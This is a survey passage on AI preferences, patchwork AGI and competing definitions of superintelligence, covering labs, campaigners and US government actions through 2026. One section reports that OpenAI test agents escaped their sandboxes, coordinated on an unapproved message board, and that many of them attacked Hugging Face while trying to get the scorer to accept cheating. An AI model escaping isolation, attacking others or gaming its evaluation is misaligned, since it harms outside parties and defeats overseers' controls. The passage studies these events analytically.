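Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly. They first confirmed the basic finding by repeating the ranking procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the request and low in the other. Three other language models judged the two texts without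 knowing which was which.

Promising the models a preferred outcome did not reliably improve their writing, as it should have if the rankings worked as motives. Texts written with that promise won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and there was no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were capable of better work, because when the researchers stressed how important it was to do well, the resulting texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations.

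This is good evidence against treating the rankings as strong motives, but it tests only one way a preference might show. A translator on a fixed fee may care which charity receives a prize and still translate equally well in either case. The sponsor's promise was also only a sentence in a request, and nobody funded the outcomes. The models did do worse when the prize would have funded something plainly harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work they produced when the request mentioned no outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked outcomes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so these results may reflect deliberate training more than unplanned values.

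Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model has a single ranking of outcomes. They gave five models the same choices in different settings, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and also with no setting given. Over more than 1.2 million choices, the order of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated 10 lives in one place as equal to 10 in another with no setting given might treat them as equal to about 25 when writing a news article.

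This shows that a figure such as ten American lives for one Japanese life is not a fixed property of a model. It does not show that models have no preferences, since people also express themselves differently in a newspaper and among friends. In a related experiment on countries, the same researchers found that the most capable model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, while the smallest model's differed in 15. Even a larger model that answers one form of question consistently may therefore choose inconsistently across situations.

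A better test would record what models do when a choice has consequences within a task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which uses choices between real tasks, cites a study of this kind by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that different models state almost identical values but often behave otherwise.

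Models may therefore have tendencies that guide their actions, but a questionnaire is a poor way to find them. Training has produced orderly rankings that nobody wrote down. It has not been shown to produce final goals, which a model would pursue across many situations, changing its methods when necessary.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Both lines of research look for goals in a single program or model, but in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general intelligence. For example, one agent might search legal records, another check the accounts and a third negotiate with suppliers. If they could find one another and pass work along, together they might run an import business that none of them could run alone.

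The proposal describes two ways this could happen. Agents could form something like a company, with a common purpose and a division of labour. They could also trade in something like a market, where each pursues its own goals and prices carry information between them. For example, when bread becomes more expensive, farmers have a reason to grow more wheat, though none of them has decided how much the country needs.

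The two kinds would differ in whether they had a goal. A company of agents might meet the four conditions for treating a network as one agent, since its members would work towards a common result and could change course together. A market would probably not meet them, because buyers and sellers want different things. A patchwork could therefore have general ability without having a single goal, as with some forms of collective superintelligence.

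People would still design the agents, the means of payment and the rules of exchange. Only the general intelligence of the whole might be unplanned, and it might also go unnoticed, because testing any single agent would not reveal it. The proposal includes a mechanism, unlike Vinge's idea of a network that "wakes up", but it is an argument about what could happen, not an observation. The example of human companies supports it only in part. Companies achieve more than their members could alone, but those members already have general intelligence, while the proposal needs general intelligence to come from agents that lack it.

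### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated in a way that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had placed each agent in its own "sandbox", a computing environment meant to isolate it. The agents communicated anyway, and many took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI's premises.

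In a summary of the investigators' report, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds, from the same report, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the test was scored.

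The case can be checked against the four conditions for a single agent:

- Information reached the parts that acted on it, through the message board.
- The actions of about 700 agents contributed to one effort, though some 500 agents did not join it.
- The effort went on for several days. According to Greenblatt, it included coordinated research and development aimed at getting the scorer to accept cheating. This suggests that the agents adjusted their methods, which is what the third condition requires.
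- It is much less clear that the group had a goal beyond those of its members. All the agents were taking the same test, and each had its own reason to want a high score.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. If 700 students each want to pass an exam and share a stolen answer sheet, their individual wishes explain most of what happens, but knowing how they organised themselves would still help a lot in predicting which student would copy which page. The agents did more than accumulate results, because they built on one another's work. But their cooperation does not show that a new agent with its own goal arose.

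In early 2025 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* said there was no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The July incident is the closest thing to one so far, but the investigators had six days, and their account of the motive is a reconstruction. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the records were not always reliable evidence of what the agents had done.

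OpenAI had also supplied more of this than the word "emergence" might suggest. It trained the agents to pursue tasks persistently and gave them a test to take, but nobody instructed them to cooperate or to attack another company. Their methods, and perhaps a shared instrumental goal, arose unplanned but served a task that people had set.

### How far these results are from superintelligence

The results support different senses of emergence, and they fall short of an unplanned superintelligence for different reasons.

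| Result | Sense of emergence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites and resistance in Tierra | By training, in the form of selection | Any ability beyond copying, and a goal that an individual program pursues |
| Copiers from random code | Chance at first, then selection | The same |
| Consistent rankings in language models | By training | Good evidence that the rankings direct what the models do |
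| Patchwork AGI | By combination | An actual example, and ability beyond the human level |
| Cooperating agents in July 2026 | By combination, at least in part | Evidence of a goal that belongs to the group, and superiority in most other fields |

Self-copying programs are the furthest from meeting Bostrom's definition, since a Tierra program could not add up a list of numbers. Simple replicators did eventually evolve into people, so this route to intelligence exists, but it took billions of years in an environment far richer than 60,000 instructions of memory. In one run that favoured large programs, Tierra's programs grew past 23,000 instructions with no apparent limit, but a longer program is not necessarily more intelligent.

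Language models are much closer to superintelligence in ability, but that ability did not come from their preferences. Developers spent large sums to make the models capable, and the preference rankings arose as a by-product. A more consistent ranking would not make a model better at medicine or engineering. The ranking would matter if a superintelligent model acted on it, but the experiments so far do not show that greater ability leads models to act on their rankings.

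The July agents came closest to combining high ability with unplanned behaviour. They were highly skilled in one field, computer security, and shared what they learned on a scale that no human team could easily match. But adding more of the same agents would not have supplied skills they all lacked.

So far, the least designed goal-like behaviour has appeared in the least capable programs, while the most capable agents have worked on tasks that people gave them.

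## Definitions used by laboratories, campaigners and governments, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, companies, campaigners and governments used the word "superintelligence" in plans, petitions and orders, although nobody had settled whether such a machine would have goals of its own. Most kept Bostrom's idea of a mind far ahead of people in nearly every field. Their definitions differ most on autonomy. The definition in a US Senate bill includes autonomy as a requirement, Microsoft describes a superintelligence with little autonomy, and most other definitions do not mention it.

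### Laboratories and companies

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th. At the top level, a "superhuman" system outperforms all people. Morris and colleagues rated narrow and general systems separately. They listed the chess program Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system, but had no example of a superhuman general system, which they call "artificial superintelligence".

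Shane Legg was one of Morris's co-authors, but the scale has little in common with the formula he wrote with Hutter, because it measures machines entirely against people. It also sets no margin by which a machine must outperform people to reach the top level. If the best human translator scored 96 out of 100 on a test and a machine scored 97, the machine would be at the top level for translation, but it would not "far surpass" her as Good required. The scale uses "general" to mean a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which is narrower than Good's "all" or Bostrom's "virtually all".

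Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale in the same paper, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself. They argue that greater ability makes greater autonomy possible but not necessary, so a superintelligence in their sense could remain a tool.

*From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as AI with roughly the ability of the median person. It reserves the term "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for AI with superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". Because current models already outperform people in many respects, the first AGI under this definition would also be superhuman at many tasks. The paper deliberately leaves the boundary between AGI and ASI vague because ability is continuous on Legg and Hutter's measure. A vague boundary is adequate for discussing how AGI might lead to ASI, but anyone who wants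 to allow AGI and forbid superintelligence has to specify where the boundary is.

OpenAI also defines superintelligence by its distance from AGI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever describe it as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The company's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Together, the two documents suggest that a superintelligence would be highly autonomous, though OpenAI does not say so. The charter counts only work that someone would pay for, so a machine could be AGI by that standard and still be bad at unpaid tasks such as comforting a friend.

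Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He describes a system that would help its owner reach her goals, make things and be a better friend, and contrasts it with a superintelligence directed centrally to automate all valuable work. He does not define superintelligence or say how capable the system would have to be. In Bostrom's terms, it sounds like a genie because it serves one master, but closer to a sovereign because helping someone become the person she wants to be is a task with no natural end.

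Microsoft uses the term "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, describes it as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He contrasts it with an unbounded entity that has a high degree of autonomy, and prefers systems for particular fields, such as medicine. This makes good behaviour part of the meaning of the term. A machine that stopped serving people would no longer be a humanist superintelligence, but losing the label would not make it any safer.

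A system that excelled only at diagnosis would also fail Bostrom's definition. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such a system a "savant", meaning one that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold are both savants. The paper rejects the alternative name "narrow superintelligence" because it is longer and corrupts the meaning that Good and Bostrom gave the word. Microsoft uses "superintelligence" in roughly the narrow sense that the paper rejects.

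### Campaigners and strategists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closest to Bostrom's wording, describing superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence. They propose a form of deterrence, in which a country that saw a rival close to building a superintelligence could threaten to sabotage the project.

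Deterrence of this kind depends on judging, before a machine is built, whether it will be a superintelligence. One government might believe that a rival's new data centre will produce one, while the rival expects a very good programming assistant. The definition cannot settle that disagreement, because the definition concerns how a finished machine performs.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, at least where there is room to do much better than people. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The condition about room for improvement fixes a small fault in Good's definition. Nobody can far surpass a careful player of noughts and crosses, because good play always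 leads to a draw.

Yudkowsky and Soares include "steering" in their definition, which makes goal-directed ability part of it. A system can steer without having goals of its own, as a route planner does when it steers towards any destination that a driver types in. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that training would give a superintelligence its own goals, and a reader could accept their definition but reject that argument.

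In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The preamble refers to a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". As with Bostrom's 2014 wording, it is unclear whether the machine has to outperform the best chemist or the whole chemical industry. The statement does not mention autonomy, though it contrasts superintelligence with useful AI tools.

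*Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. This standard is much higher than the one in *From AGI to ASI*, which is the median person. A system that worked alone and slightly outdid the best people in every profession would be AGI by the first definition and well on the way to superintelligence by the second.

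*Keep the Future Human* distinguishes superintelligence mainly by scale. Such systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous amounts of information at once, and form groups larger and more effective than any human group. They could replace companies and nations as well as individuals. Like Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, this compares the machine with organisations.

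A ban on superintelligence has to work before the machine exists, so its supporters need something they can measure in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit how much computing developers may use to train a model, and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

### The Senate bill of 2025

Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

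1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control, with unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second condition sets a much lower standard than Bostrom did. If there were 20 equally important domains, a system that equalled people in 11 and performed very poorly in the other nine would meet it. That standard is closer to most definitions of AGI.

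The first condition requires autonomy, so on its own it would exclude an oracle that only answers questions. But the bill also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify. An oracle built on a language model might therefore count, since a short program can turn such a model into an agent.

The third condition makes danger part of the definition, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything but stayed reliably under control would not be an artificial superintelligence under the Senate bill. Microsoft could in principle build what it calls a superintelligence without meeting the bill's definition. The condition is also very loose. Because the text includes both "potentially" and "could plausibly", an official could defend either including a capable model or leaving it out.

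The bill's duties apply to companies developing "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the systems meet this definition of superintelligence. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those who refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence, and would draw up options for responding, which could include nationalisation.

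A computing threshold is easy to check, but it does not measure ability. If training became ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had needed 10²⁶, and the bill would not cover the new model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a writer at Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the bill "an exciting step" but noted a few small problems. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as proposed but not enacted; its copy of the bill dates from February 2026.

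### The White House's "Super Intelligence"

Exactly a year after the senators introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Section 3 of the order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to the technologies and systems that US law already calls artificial intelligence.

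That older definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. A chess program fits, since a person sets the objective of winning and the program decides on moves that change the board. A spam filter probably fits too. The order's definition therefore includes the narrow programs that Good and Bostrom excluded. It does not require a system to have any particular level of ability or to start work unasked.

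The order does refer to ability when it gives its reason, stating that today's leading systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence and "increasingly represent" a new era of Super Intelligence. The definition, however, also covers the least capable systems.

Public relations played a large part in the choice of "super intelligence" as US agencies' new name for AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, says the old name implies mere imitation of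 human thought.

The order's legal effect is small so far. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the order changes no statute, places no duties on companies and contains no penalties. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal documents may come to use different terms from state laws and international technical standards.

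The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. It does not specify whether the proposal will be published. That same Saturday, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal procedure with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge the rule in court for forcing them to use particular words.

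If Congress passed the Senate bill while the order was in force, the Department of Energy would test "super intelligence" to find out whether it might become "artificial superintelligence".

On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. The controls cover risks such as biological weapons and models that break into other systems.

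The accord seems to contain no definition of "super intelligence", and its commitments do not depend on one. They apply to every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", whether or not those models surpass any human. The controls on break-ins treat autonomous behaviour as a danger to prevent, not as part of the term's definition. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the accord is voluntary and specifies no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

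The administration has since used the name for a new body. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members.

The United States and China use different names for their talks. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September. China's statement a day later, covered by The Express Tribune, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington said that both sides had agreed to the new term, while Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of it. Neither government appears to have defined the term for the talks. The two names describe the same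 subject if "Super Intelligence" is used as the executive order defines it, but if it is used in Bostrom's sense, the Chinese name is far broader and would allow talks on anything from face recognition to translation.

### Five cases

Whether a particular system qualifies depends on the definition. The table compares five cases under Good's definition, Bostrom's, and the Senate bill's, which is the more demanding of the two official American definitions. The emulated mind is an ordinary person's, running 10,000 times faster than a brain. GPT-6 Astra is the model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The group of agents is the one that attacked Hugging Face in July.

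| Case | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 | Senate bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No, one activity | No, one field | No, one domain | No, one domain |
| Large company | No, not a machine | No, not an intellect | No, not far enough beyond other groups | No, not AI |
| Emulated mind at high speed | Doubtful | Doubtful, only "weak" superintelligence | Yes, a speed superintelligence | Probably |
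| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Group of AI agents | No | No | No | Arguable, but only for the model they run on |

The definitions disagree most about emulated minds. A copy of a competent bookkeeper running at 10,000 times normal speed could fit 40 years of study into a day and a half, so she could learn medicine, law and engineering within a week. Bostrom's 2014 book counts her as superintelligent for her speed alone, but she might never meet Good's definition, which requires her to write as well as the best novelist.

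The Senate bill would probably include her for different reasons. After some study, she would match people in most domains, she could plan and work alone, and someone with access to her file could alter how she thinks. The bill's definition of AI refers to objectives that people set, so the definition fits her best if somebody gives her work to do.

The July agents excelled only at computer security, while Good and Bostrom require excellence in much more than one field. The agents also did not come close to outperforming every existing organisation, as a collective superintelligence would have to. The Senate bill refers to AI that enables "a device or software" to do certain things, so an official would probably assess the underlying model. A group of specialised agents could therefore fall outside the bill if no single model had general ability.

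Under the executive order, all five cases except the company would be "Super Intelligence", or at least could be if people gave them objectives.

### A leading model against the definitions

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to judge because its test results conflict. One test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

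The 37-point difference between those scores comes from the harness, the software around the model. Anyone who applies a definition of superintelligence to Astra therefore has to say whether "Astra" includes the harness. Bennett's complaint about software has some force here, since the model's ability depends on the software it runs in. Even the higher score would not show superintelligence, because a test that people can solve completely cannot show that a machine is far ahead of them. The foundation says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

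Mathematics gives better evidence of superiority. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Few mathematicians could do as well across so many branches of mathematics. But the test doesn't measure the ability to find questions worth asking, which is much of a mathematician's skill, because somebody else chose the problems and knew that they had answers.

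METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Sixteen hours is impressive, but a 50 per cent success rate is too low for projects that depend on several such tasks. If a project needs five in a row, or about two weeks of a person's work, and each has an even chance of success with nobody correcting failures, the model finishes the project about 3 per cent of the time.

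AI agents still often need people to correct them. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, and Opus 4.8 is an earlier model than Astra, but the agents failed in judgement, which Bostrom's early definitions include as wisdom.

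Astra therefore does not meet Good's or Bostrom's definition, even though it may greatly exceed people in several domains. The Senate bill's definition is harder to apply, because people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether Astra qualifies. Some could argue that it does because it matches people on most cognitive tests, works for hours at a time, and belongs to a family of agents that have already broken out of isolation. Others could argue that an agent that needs help with half its successful tasks does not work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches".

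*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* has no name for such a system either. In its diagram, a superintelligence is ahead of people in 17 of 20 domains and a savant is ahead in two. A model that was far ahead in eight, roughly level in six and behind in six would be neither. The leading models of late 2026 probably fall between the two, although there is no agreed list of 20 domains.

### Who thinks it is near

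The people who call superintelligence near mostly run companies that are trying to build it. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and a month later Zuckerberg described it as "now in sight". They have detailed knowledge of unreleased models, but also a strong interest in persuading investors. The executive order comes closest to an official claim that superintelligence has begun to arrive, but the order is poor evidence of this because it also covers spam filters.

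Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, let alone anything beyond it, the magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He objects to this method, not to superintelligence as such, since he is working on a different kind of AI. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, disputed that Astra was even AGI.

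Forecasters also expect a long wait on average, but for an unusually demanding definition of "AGI". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute calls this level "AGI", but a machine that outdid nine in ten lawyers, physicists and novelists at their own work would be well beyond the median person, the standard used in *From AGI to ASI*. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert's answer was 2050. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
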